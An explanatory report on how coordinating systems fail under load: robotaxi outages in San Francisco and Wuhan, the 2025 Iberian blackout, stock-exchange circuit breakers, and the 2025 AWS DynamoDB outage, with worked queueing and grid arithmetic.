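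The number of cars that stopped is unclear. In January, a Waymo representative told a city commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". He declined to give the total or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Local News Matters reported that more than 1,500 vehicles became inoperable, more than the estimated size of the fleet. The figure may count stoppages rather than cars, since one car could stop several times.

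### The arithmetic of a queue for help

Remote assistance works well when few cars need help at once. Suppose a company with several thousand cars has 50 helpers, and each takes a minute to answer a request. A power cut raises requests to 80 a minute for half an hour. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so by the end of the half hour 900 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 18 minutes. Requests then fall to 20 a minute, so the queue shrinks by 30 a minute and takes another half hour to clear.

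Let c be the number of requests that helpers can answer each minute, a the number arriving during the surge, b the number arriving afterwards, and t the length of the surge in minutes. Then:

Requests waiting at the end of the surge = (a − c)t

Wait for a new request = (a − c)t / c

Time to clear the queue = (a − c)t / (c − b)

Recovery is slow if new work keeps arriving, as with an airline's backlog of crew changes. If 45 requests a minute were still coming in after the surge, clearing the same 900 would take three hours. With ten more helpers, the queue would peak at 600 and the longest wait would be 10 minutes. If new requests then fell to 20 a minute, the queue would clear in 15 minutes instead of 30.

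The example assumes that a waiting car causes no further requests, which is optimistic if the car has stopped in a junction. Suppose each waiting car obstructs others often enough to cause one extra request every half hour. With 900 cars waiting, that adds 30 requests a minute to the 20 already arriving. The helpers can answer exactly 50 a minute, so the queue stops shrinking even though the original surge is over. The queue has an upper limit, because a car already waiting for an answer sends no new requests, but much of the fleet is standing still by the time the queue reaches it.

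Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took a minute to answer, 70 staff could keep up as long as the average car requested help no more than once every 43 minutes. They would fall behind if 1,000 cars in one city each started requesting help every ten minutes, because that city alone would produce 100 requests a minute.

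Outsiders can't work out how much spare capacity remote staff have in normal times. Senator Edward Markey's office asked seven American companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Even a yearly average would not be enough, because it would hide surges in which a shared cause, such as a power cut, makes many cars ask for help at once.

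### More than a shortage of helpers

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune it was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He did not think the cars' own software had failed. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems, and he worried about the effect thousands of stopped robotaxis would have after an earthquake.

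An automatic rule could have made that decision earlier. If the company in the invented example stopped accepting rides whenever the expected wait for a helper passed two minutes, it would stop a little over three minutes into the surge, when 100 requests were waiting. This would keep the company from sending more cars into the affected area long before a mayor could hear about the problem. The rule alone would not clear the road, because cars already carrying passengers would still meet dark signals and need somewhere to park.

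Waymo's figures also suggest that the number of helpers may not be the whole explanation. If all 7,000 crossings took place within three hours and every one needed a confirmation, there would have been about 39 requests a minute, which 70 helpers could handle at a minute each. This is only a rough check, because Waymo may have had fewer helpers in December, the helpers also served other cities, the requests may have come in bursts, and the 7,000 excludes cars that never got across. Still, many requests probably took much longer than a minute.

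Poor phone coverage may be one reason. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* said the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. Extra helpers would do little good if the cars could not reach them. In the same article, Rodney Brooks, who founded the robot maker iRobot, said that drivers can go round one stalled Waymo, but several together are much harder to pass.

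Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that Waymo may have managed its queue of requests badly. He called this speculation, but said he had seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry. Pictures from the evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, helpers may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

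Suppose car A is waiting to turn and car B is standing in its way. A's request is next in the queue, and B's is 300 places behind. A helper correctly confirms that A may go, but B is still in the way, so A sends another request and joins the back of the queue. If the software had put B first, two answers would have freed both cars. Sorting the queue this way requires a map of which cars are blocking which and somebody with authority over the whole group, and a helper who sees one car's cameras has neither.

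### Fewer questions from the cars

After the outage, Waymo changed its cars as well as its help desk. It began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dead traffic lights "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders. Sending the cars this information is probably the most effective change, because it reduces the number of requests to the help desk, which works even when phone coverage is poor. In the invented example, cutting the surge from 80 requests a minute to 50 would prevent the queue.

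The change also removes a human check from some crossings. The change's value depends on how often that check prevented a mistake, a figure Waymo has not published. The check can fail. Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. Waymo describes such help as advice that the car can reject.

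At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. The company and the city agreed that they relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars, according to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, said police and other responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Waymo's fallback therefore relied on people who were already busy with the emergency.

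After the changes, Waymo's cars were involved in another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, which led a city supervisor to send the company a letter of inquiry, according to KQED. This breakdown involved a holiday crowd rather than a power cut, so the first repair may have worked, but it suggests that fixing the response to dark signals was not enough.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The San Francisco disruption began with a power cut that affected everyone, but police traced a robotaxi outage in Wuhan to the robotaxi system itself. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had more than 1,000 cars in the city. According to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that some of them were blocking roads. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure',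 police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped.

Many robotaxis stopped where they were, some in the fast lane of an expressway with traffic passing on both sides, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). Other vehicles ran into a few of them, but the police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic, and a few stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

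Passengers' experiences with the emergency button varied widely. One reached a member of staff after about ten seconds, was told about a network fault and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another said the system repeatedly cut him off and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Baidu may have had the same problem as Waymo, too many people needing help at once, but it has given no figures for its remote staff that night.

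The police's preliminary judgement was a "system failure", but the investigation was continuing. On 2 April, a city transport official said the authorities would publish their conclusions and the company's corrections. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed.

Press reports go further. 凤凰网科技 calls the outage a fault in Baidu's cloud system, the remote computers that support the fleet. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology commentary, writes that the cars lost contact with the cloud, triggering a safety routine that stopped them in place, but it names no official source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown more likely than a driving software failure, but he was speaking as an outside expert to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system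 fragility at scale*.

The passengers' accounts fit this theory. Wang describes a man whose car stopped on an elevated road and, about half an hour later, played a recorded message about a "network issue". But a passenger would probably hear the same message whether the mobile network had failed, a server had crashed, or a faulty update had stopped the cars from connecting. These causes call for different repairs, and a second mobile network would help only with the first.

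The number of cars that stopped also gives a clue, though a weak one, to whether the whole fleet shared the fault. If it was close to 100, about nine in ten of Baidu's cars in Wuhan did not stop in traffic. Some of those were presumably parked or charging, but others may have used a different server or software version and so not had the fault. Baidu could settle this by publishing how many cars were on the road and how many of those stopped.

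### Where a car stops

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its trip. The usual example is a stop on the hard shoulder. In *Comparing Robotaxis*, written after rides with both companies in early 2025, Smith said he did not know what either company's cars would do if remote staff failed to respond. The two stoppages have partly answered that question by showing that cars from both companies could end up stationary in a traffic lane.

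Smith thinks this should affect how regulators classify the cars. Both companies describe their systems as level 4, meaning the car can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. He argues that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may belong in level 3. He also wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Unless planners know that the cars will leave the road during an outage, they have to plan for blocked ambulances rather than just parked cars.

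The companies also use people differently. Smith writes that Baidu's remote staff steered, braked and accelerated a car with vehicle-like controls, whereas Waymo's staff answer questions and leave the driving to the car. A remote driver can move a car when its software can't handle the situation. But remote driving needs a good connection for the whole manoeuvre, not just for the moment it takes to answer a question. Both companies need cars that can get out of the way on their own if the connection fails.

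Waymo kept some contact with its fleet, so it could tell the cars to pull over and park. If the press reports from Wuhan are right, Baidu had lost the link it needed to do this. Zhu thought the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. If only communication failed, they could presumably still detect the road and steer, and they stopped in the lane because of how Baidu had designed them. The case of the passenger on the elevated road offers some support for this, since his car did leave the main carriageway, though only after the emergency system responded.

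Stopping immediately may have looked cautious for a single car, because one stationary car with its hazard lights on is a familiar hazard, and a car that has lost contact might have other faults too. But a hundred cars following the same rule together can close a ring road. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who think the design of the safe-stop mechanism may not have accounted for this effect on public traffic. A better rule would probably have several steps. For example, the car could drive slowly to the next exit, try the shoulder if that fails, and stop in a lane only if it can't rely on its sensors.

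China may soon require something similar. 数智研究社 reports that a draft national standard, completed in June 2026, would make driverless cars handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance with their own systems. Traffic signals have long had a similar local fallback, kept in the roadside cabinet. The task is harder for a car, which has to find a safe place to stop among moving traffic rather than just repeat a timetable.

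Baidu suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April and restarted it in three districts about four months later. FintecDaily describes a limited restart on simpler roads away from the centre, with rides easy to get in one district and hard to get in another. A partial restart is a sensible precaution because fewer cars on quieter roads would do less damage if the fault returned. In Dongguan, the company was reportedly holding safety drills and inspecting vehicles before resuming service (Hu, *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis*). China froze new permits for the whole industry and began issuing test licences again after nearly three months (Tessier, 2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*).

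The clearest published change is to Apollo Go's risk notice for passengers, which was updated on 18 August to list network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that users accept by ordering a ride. Like Meta's terms for AI-made ads, the notice moves some of the responsibility to customers, who can do nothing about the faults. It also offers no protection to drivers behind a stopped robotaxi, who have not accepted these risks.

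Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. A useful drill for Baidu would be to disconnect 20 cars from the cloud at the same time on a closed road and count how many leave the traffic lanes without help.

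## Failures faster than manual control

A robotaxi stopped in traffic can wait a few minutes for help, but some failures run their course in seconds. A person can correct a failure only if four steps fit into the time available:

Detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time until the remedy stops working

Suppose a control-room operator needs 10 seconds to notice an alarm, 20 to work out the cause, 20 to choose a remedy and 30 to carry it out. This 80-second response is fast enough if the remedy still works after two minutes, but too slow if it stops working after one. With a one-minute limit, even a better display that cut diagnosis to 5 seconds would not help, because the response would still take 65. The operator would have to keep a larger safety margin beforehand or rely on an automatic device.

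In the American blackout of 2003, operators in Ohio had about an hour and a half to act but lacked a correct picture of the grid. When the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, 24 seconds passed between the first major loss of generation and their separation from the French grid. No AI was at fault; the equipment was conventional, and people operated some of the most important switches by hand.

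### Why voltage rises when less power flows

Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a network. Spain's main transmission lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Very high voltage can damage equipment, so protective devices disconnect a power plant when the voltage passes a set limit.

Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, the flow of energy back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of equipment in an alternating-current network. This flow does no useful work, and engineers measure it in megavars. Voltage rises where there is too much reactive power and falls where equipment absorbs it. Power plants can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to the grid when voltage is high.

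A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. If V is its voltage, I is its current, and b and x are constants for the line, then roughly:

Net reactive power from the line = bV² − xI²

Suppose a line produces 60 megavars and absorbs 60. If the current halves, the line absorbs a quarter as much, or 15 megavars, and the surplus of 45 pushes the voltage up. A lightly loaded grid therefore tends to have high voltage.

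### Remedies that used up the margin

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate. The panel published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), sets out the sequence and causes.

Between 12:03 and 12:22, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, followed a protocol it had agreed with its French counterpart, reducing exports and connecting more lines. These steps stopped the swings, but they left less current on each line, so voltage rose.

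Red Eléctrica's own report, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), adds that the operator cut exports by accepting the most competitive offers to reduce output. Most of these offers came from solar plants in the south. Choosing by price, as is normal in dispatch, therefore reduced the load on the long lines running north and raised voltage more than cuts closer to France would have.

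Red Eléctrica also asked for another gas plant in the south to help control voltage. The plant it chose needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid collapsed about ten minutes after the request.

Staff were already busy that morning, with more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. Software that checks whether a grid can survive its next fault typically runs every five or ten minutes, so after a burst of switching, staff may be relying on results that no longer match the grid.

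EPRI also listened to recordings of calls between control rooms. Red Eléctrica's staff knew that the south was short of plants able to control voltage, and they mentioned the merit order as an obstacle to getting more. The recordings do not show whether they thought they could depart from it. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for the review and had an interest in drawing attention to Red Eléctrica's decisions. Even so, an operator should not have to work out during an emergency whether an override is allowed.

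### From the first trip to the last connection

At 12:32 the voltage began to rise quickly. The table combines the panel's times with those in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the full report.

| Time | Event | Seconds from first major trip |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points | −57 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 megawatts | 0 |
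| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnect | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts starts to disconnect across several provinces | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 24 |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses | 27 |

The operator in the earlier example, who needs 80 seconds, would have finished at 12:33:20 even if they had started at the first sign of rising voltage. By then the peninsula's grid was already losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

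The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars. Losing them raised the voltage, which caused other plants to disconnect, and each of those losses raised it further. Suppose every megawatt lost leads to another g megawatts disconnecting, which in turn leads to g² more, and so on. If g is less than 1:

Total loss = initial loss / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the loss of 355 megawatts would grow to 710 and stop. If g is 1 or more, the losses would continue until no vulnerable plants are left.

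A wide gap between normal voltage and the voltage at which plants disconnect keeps g small. The gap was narrow in Spain, where the 400-kilovolt network could operate at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. The rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, and many plants had protective settings that did not match the rules.

High voltage was also hard to detect. Just before the Granada trip, the voltage on the transmission side of the transformer was below 418 kV, well within Spain's limits. Red Eléctrica infers that the voltage was too high on the plants' side. This can happen because a transformer's voltage ratio takes time to adjust. If the ratio is set to turn 375 kV into 220 kV and the grid rises to 418 kV before the ratio changes, the plants' side reaches 245 kV, the top of its normal range. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reports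 that transmission operators could not observe these high voltages at the substations that collect power from several plants. Even a faster operator watching the main network would therefore have had little warning.

### Reactors that waited for a person

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. The other 42% was not, mainly because the power swings in the preceding half hour had pulled voltage down and staff had disconnected reactors to raise it. Once the swings ended and voltage rose, staff began reconnecting the reactors, which helped until 12:32. But they had to decide on each reactor and switch it by hand, and the voltage then rose faster than they could work.

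Other countries automate this step. EPRI reports that France's operator switches about half of its equipment of this kind automatically. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 devices to switch automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. But if every reactor connected at the same voltage, together they could pull it too low and then all disconnect again. Slightly different limits or delays would stagger the switching.

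In a statement published with its June report, Red Eléctrica (2025) disputes how much the reactors could have done, saying they worked correctly but were unsuitable substitutes for power plants that adjust continuously. The distinction is fair, since a reactor absorbs reactive power in one fixed step. But a fixed step in time is still better than none, and the panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

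### Plants that ignored the voltage

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. A plant producing 100 megawatts might absorb 20 megavars. If it cut its output to 50 megawatts, it would absorb only 10, even if the voltage was rising. In the last minute before the Granada trip, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and therefore absorbed less reactive power.

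*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, published by the British energy research centre UKERC (2026), explains that renewable plants can control voltage, but Spanish rules did not require them to. Red Eléctrica had identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

Large conventional plants did have to control voltage, but several met their required level less than 75% of the time. The rules set no required response time and no financial penalty for falling short. Many small rooftop solar systems disconnected, which made things worse. Neither the transmission operator nor local network companies could see or control most of these small systems.

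### Why cutting demand did not stop the collapse

Automatic load shedding disconnects customers to save the rest of the grid. If generation suddenly falls below demand on a European grid, generators slow down and the frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz. Relays measure the drop and cut off blocks of demand in stages until supply and demand balance again. They can act in a fraction of a second, without a message from a control room.

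Automatically disconnecting customers suits a simple shortage of power. When several generators failed in Britain in August 2019, automatic disconnections cut off more than a million customers, but the grid kept running and customers had power back in under an hour.

On 28 April the Spanish system also worked as its designers intended. At 49.5 hertz it disconnected about 2,000 megawatts of pumps that move water uphill to store energy, and at 49.3 hertz another 588 megawatts. Below 49 hertz it began cutting off industrial customers and local networks. Disconnecting demand also reduces the flow on the lines, and Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, notes that this raised the voltage further. The relays were therefore adding to the high voltage that had caused the shortage of generation they were correcting.

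Rooftop solar can also weaken load shedding. If a neighbourhood uses 50 megawatts and its roofs produce 30, disconnecting it reduces demand on the grid by only 20. If the roofs produce 60, disconnecting it removes 10 megawatts of supply.

Another automatic setting did harm after conditions changed. To calm the earlier swings, staff had switched a direct-current link with France to constant power, so it kept exporting 1,000 megawatts while Spain was running out of electricity. It was the last connection to fail.

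### Recommendations and the argument over blame

The panel recommended that generators respond directly to voltage wherever possible, that operators automate shunt reactors, and that Spain keep to Europe's usual range of 380 to 420 kV. It also recommended that operators check generators' protective settings and that emergency plans cover sudden voltage changes. During load shedding, relays could skip any neighbourhood that is sending power to the grid. All of this is possible with existing technology, but the recommendations are voluntary.

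Red Eléctrica agrees with much of this but emphasizes different causes. In the headline of its response to the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026), the company says it did not fail. It stresses the swings, at least nine incorrect disconnections and the weak response of conventional plants, and its list of main causes omits the manual reactors. It also points out that grid operators plan for the loss of any single element, whereas Spain lost at least nine.

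But these disconnections were a common-cause failure, because the same rise in voltage made all of them more likely. Planning for one loss at a time gives little protection when another can follow within a second.

The panel did not assign legal responsibility. Spain's regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings in April 2026. By December it had calculated its first fines, for minor breaches, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Its three most serious cases include one against Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company, and one against Iberdrola. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

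### What an automatic stop should measure

Stock exchanges have much more experience with automatic stops. Their software matches orders from thousands of traders, and many of those orders come from programs that react in thousandths of a second. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or slows such a system when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. Exchanges implement these rules in conventional software. The designers must choose the quantity, the limit, how much to stop and how to restart.

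American exchanges adopted a market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*, it operated only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997. At that time it halted trading when the index fell by a fixed number of points. A fall of 350 points triggered the first halt, but share prices had risen so much that this was only about 4.5% of the index. Trading resumed after half an hour, but the index reached the second limit about 25 minutes later and trading ended for the day. The exchanges changed the limits to percentages in 1998.

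On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment company began selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the index. A joint investigation by two US regulators found that the company's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Other programs rapidly bought and resold the contracts, which raised the volume and made the company's program sell faster. Researchers still disagree about how much of that day's stock market crash it caused.

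The Dow reached its lowest point at about 2:47 pm, down by about 9%. After 2:30 pm, only a fall of 20% would have triggered a market-wide halt. But the futures exchange had a separate rule that checked whether waiting orders were about to push the price too far. At 2:45:28 pm, this rule paused trading for five seconds. Futures prices steadied, then began to recover. A single case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the rule did respond to the shortage of buyers while a pause could still help.

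Shares had no similar protection. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their level shortly before, some at a cent a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Spain's load shedding, like the market-wide rule, did not measure the developing fault soon enough. ENTSO-E's draft *System Defence Plan* (2022) treats frequency as one of the main signs of a grid's health. Frequency is a good measure of a power shortage, but Spain's voltage problem was well advanced before the frequency dropped far enough to trigger anything.

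### How much to stop

In June 2010, US exchanges began pausing individual shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013 they replaced this with a system called limit up–limit down. It averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and, for most large companies during most of the day, blocks trades more than 5% above or below that average. A share averaging $100 can trade only between $95 and $105, so the system blocks a mistaken sale at one cent but lets other trading in the share continue. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

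On 24 August 2015, after Chinese shares fell sharply, this system halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 index briefly fell by about a quarter, though the index fell by little more than 5%.

The halts made the funds harder to price. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of 100 stocks, and 30 of them have stopped trading or have not yet opened. If each of those 30 could be worth 20% less than its last price, the fund could be worth 6% less than it appears. A cautious buyer's offer of 6% less would fall outside the usual 5% band, so the fund may stop trading too. Some funds then hit the upper limit as their prices recovered.

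A stop that covers one participant works best when others do not depend on that participant. Halting the whole market would have avoided the mismatch between funds and their shares, but it would also have stopped thousands of shares that were trading normally.

Futures trade overnight while the stock market is closed, which creates another mismatch. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* argues that rules for futures and shares should be coordinated before the stock market opens as well as during the day. Optiver is a trading firm and benefits from being able to trade both, but its argument fits what happened in August 2015, when futures reached their overnight limit just before the shares they followed began trading.

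Electricity grids have fewer places where they can be cleanly divided. The disconnection from France protected the rest of Europe, but Red Eléctrica says its protective equipment could not isolate the fault within the peninsula. Too many lines connect the peninsula's regions, and nobody could have known in advance which substations to cut off.

### Do limits calm traders or hurry them?

A halt gives people time to check the news and find buyers. But the prospect of a halt may also make people sell sooner, which economists call the magnet effect. Let q be the chance that trading stops before a patient seller can finish, L the loss from having to wait, and d the extra cost of selling immediately. It makes sense to sell at once when:

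qL > d

If being unable to sell would cost $2 a share and selling in a hurry costs 20 cents, the seller should hurry once the chance of a halt passes 10%. The sale pushes the price closer to the limit, which raises the chance of a halt for everybody else. Being unable to sell costs more in a longer halt, so closing for the day should cause more hurried selling than a short pause.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this reasoning. A new rule stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on 4 January, the first day the rule applied, and again on 7 January, when prices fell from the first limit to the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule the next day. Investors were also worried about the economy and the currency, so the rule may not have caused the falls, but the gap of two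 percentage points between the limits left little room for trading to settle.

Since 2013, the American limits have been 7%, 13% and 20%. Reaching either of the first two normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and reaching the third stops it for the rest of the day. The S&P 500 reached the first limit four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | First limit reached | Change in index by close |
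|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

The market's decline never reached the 13% limit, so it did not repeat China's rapid fall from one limit to the next. But the halts could not remove good reasons to sell, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

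The World Federation of Exchanges analysed trades and price quotations around the four halts. It found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. Traders also held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. The evidence is useful, but the federation represents the companies that operate the halts. Three of the halts also came within about six minutes of the market opening, which left little earlier trading to study.

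Theory is less favourable to circuit breakers. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 paper by the economist Hui Chen and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker. As MIT Sloan describes it, the rule generally lowers share prices in the model even before it halts trading, and it can make large falls more likely. The model isolates the effect of the rule, which nobody can do with the real events of March 2020, but its results apply only as far as real investors resemble those in the model.

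An earlier study of Taiwan's stock exchange, published in 2003, found clear signs that prices accelerated towards the upper daily limit and weaker signs that they did so towards the lower one. Overall, the evidence suggests that a short halt with a distant second limit does little harm and may calm trading, while closely spaced limits and long closures are riskier. The US regulator asked the exchanges to study the four market-wide halts, which they did in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), and it made the market-wide rules permanent in 2022.

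### Starting again

An exchange can restart trading quite easily by collecting orders during the pause and holding an auction to find the price at which the most shares can change hands. After August 2015, US exchanges agreed that a paused share would not resume trading until its main exchange had reopened it, and that the pause could continue if buying and selling orders remained badly out of balance. Restarting after a fixed time is simpler, but trading can resume before there are enough buyers.

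Restarting a grid is much harder, because most power stations need electricity to start. Staff have to begin with the few that don't, connect them to small areas and then join those areas together. In Spain, several of these attempts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Some generators and local network companies also lost voice communications. The transmission system was not fully restored until about 4 am the next day.

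González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports the regulator's warning that Spain has never fully tested its restoration process. The European panel recommended realistic tests and joint training at least every three years, and emergency communications that work for 24 hours without public telephone networks.

The choice of limit should depend partly on how hard the system is to restart. An exchange can accept an occasional unnecessary halt because trading usually resumes within minutes. A false alarm that shut down a national grid could leave people without power overnight, so its automatic devices need to start correcting the voltage well before anything has to disconnect.

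## When the coordinating system itself stops

Sometimes the orchestration layer stops and participants get no new instructions. This happened at the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 and in British air traffic control in August 2023. Both ran conventional software with backup copies. At AWS, the copies interfered with each other. In Britain, the backup failed seconds after the main system, because of the same fault.

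### How AWS lost a database's address

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells to customers and uses for many of its own programs. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. DNS returns the numerical addresses of load balancers, which spread requests across many machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which need frequent changes as machines fail and new ones are added.

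Two programs do this work. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a plan for which ones to use and how much traffic to send to each. The Enactor applies the plan to one address after another. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres, so updates continue if one group fails.

Late on 19 October, two of these copies interfered with each other in the Northern Virginia region. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

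1. Copy A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force and starts to apply it, but runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner keeps producing newer plans, and copy B quickly applies plan 110 to every address.
3. Copy B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 110.
4. At about the same moment, copy A reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and writes plan 100 over plan 110.
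5. The clean-up deletes plan 100, which removes every numerical address from the record.

From 11:48 pm Pacific time, no program could make a new connection to DynamoDB through that address.

Copy A's check was correct when it ran, but it ran only once, before the delays, and its result was out of date by the time copy A wrote to the main address. A check at the moment of writing would have prevented the error. Each write was already a transaction, which kept two copies from mixing their plans at one address but did not stop an old plan from replacing a new one. The clean-up also needed a check, so that it would skip any plan still in use. DynamoDB would then have run on an old list of load balancers, most of which probably still worked.

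This error could not have happened with a single Enactor, because it would have finished with plan 100 before starting on plan 110. But if that Enactor had failed, the addresses would have stopped changing until somebody restarted it. Another option is to keep three copies and let only one write at a time, but that requires another service to select which copy writes, and AWS had kept the Enactor's dependencies to a minimum so that it would be usable in any emergency.

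The Enactors could not repair the empty record either. Deleting the plan in use had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three copies from applying a new plan, so engineers had to intervene.

By 12:38 am they had traced the outage to DNS. Some of their own tools had also failed, and they didn't get the most important ones working until 1:15 am. They restored all the DNS records by 2:25 am. Customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes, as the old DNS records cached on their computers expired.

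### Congestive collapse

DynamoDB had recovered, but EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, had not. A program manages the physical servers that EC2 runs on and holds a lease on each one. The lease is a record that expires unless the program checks the server every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual servers that were already running continued normally, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

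At 2:25 am the manager program began setting up all the missing leases. There were so many that attempts expired before the program could finish them. More work then joined the queue to try again, and the program stopped making progress. This is congestive collapse. A task that joins the back of a queue finishes in time only if:

Tasks waiting / tasks completed per minute < minutes before a task expires

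Suppose 100,000 servers need leases, the program can set up 2,000 a minute, and each attempt expires after 10 minutes. The first 20,000 succeed. The other 80,000 attempts then expire together, and a new attempt for each server joins the queue behind them. If the program spends as long on an expired attempt as on a live one, it needs 40 minutes to clear the expired ones. By then the new attempts have expired too, so the program keeps working at full speed but sets up no more leases.

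The same program could do the whole job in 50 minutes if somebody emptied the queue and let in 15,000 servers at a time. Each batch would take seven and a half minutes, which is within the limit. The program could also discard expired attempts without working on them.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers cautiously tried several remedies for almost two hours before finding one that worked. At 4:14 am they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager program, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease. Southwest's crew scheduling got stuck in a similar way in 2022, but moving crews out of an airport is much harder than clearing a computer's queue.

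The backlog then moved to the program that gives new servers their network settings. This program fell behind at 6:21 am and caught up by 10:36 am. In between, customers could start a server but not always connect to it. To keep the load down, AWS was also rejecting some customers' requests, and it did not lift the last of these limits until 1:50 pm.

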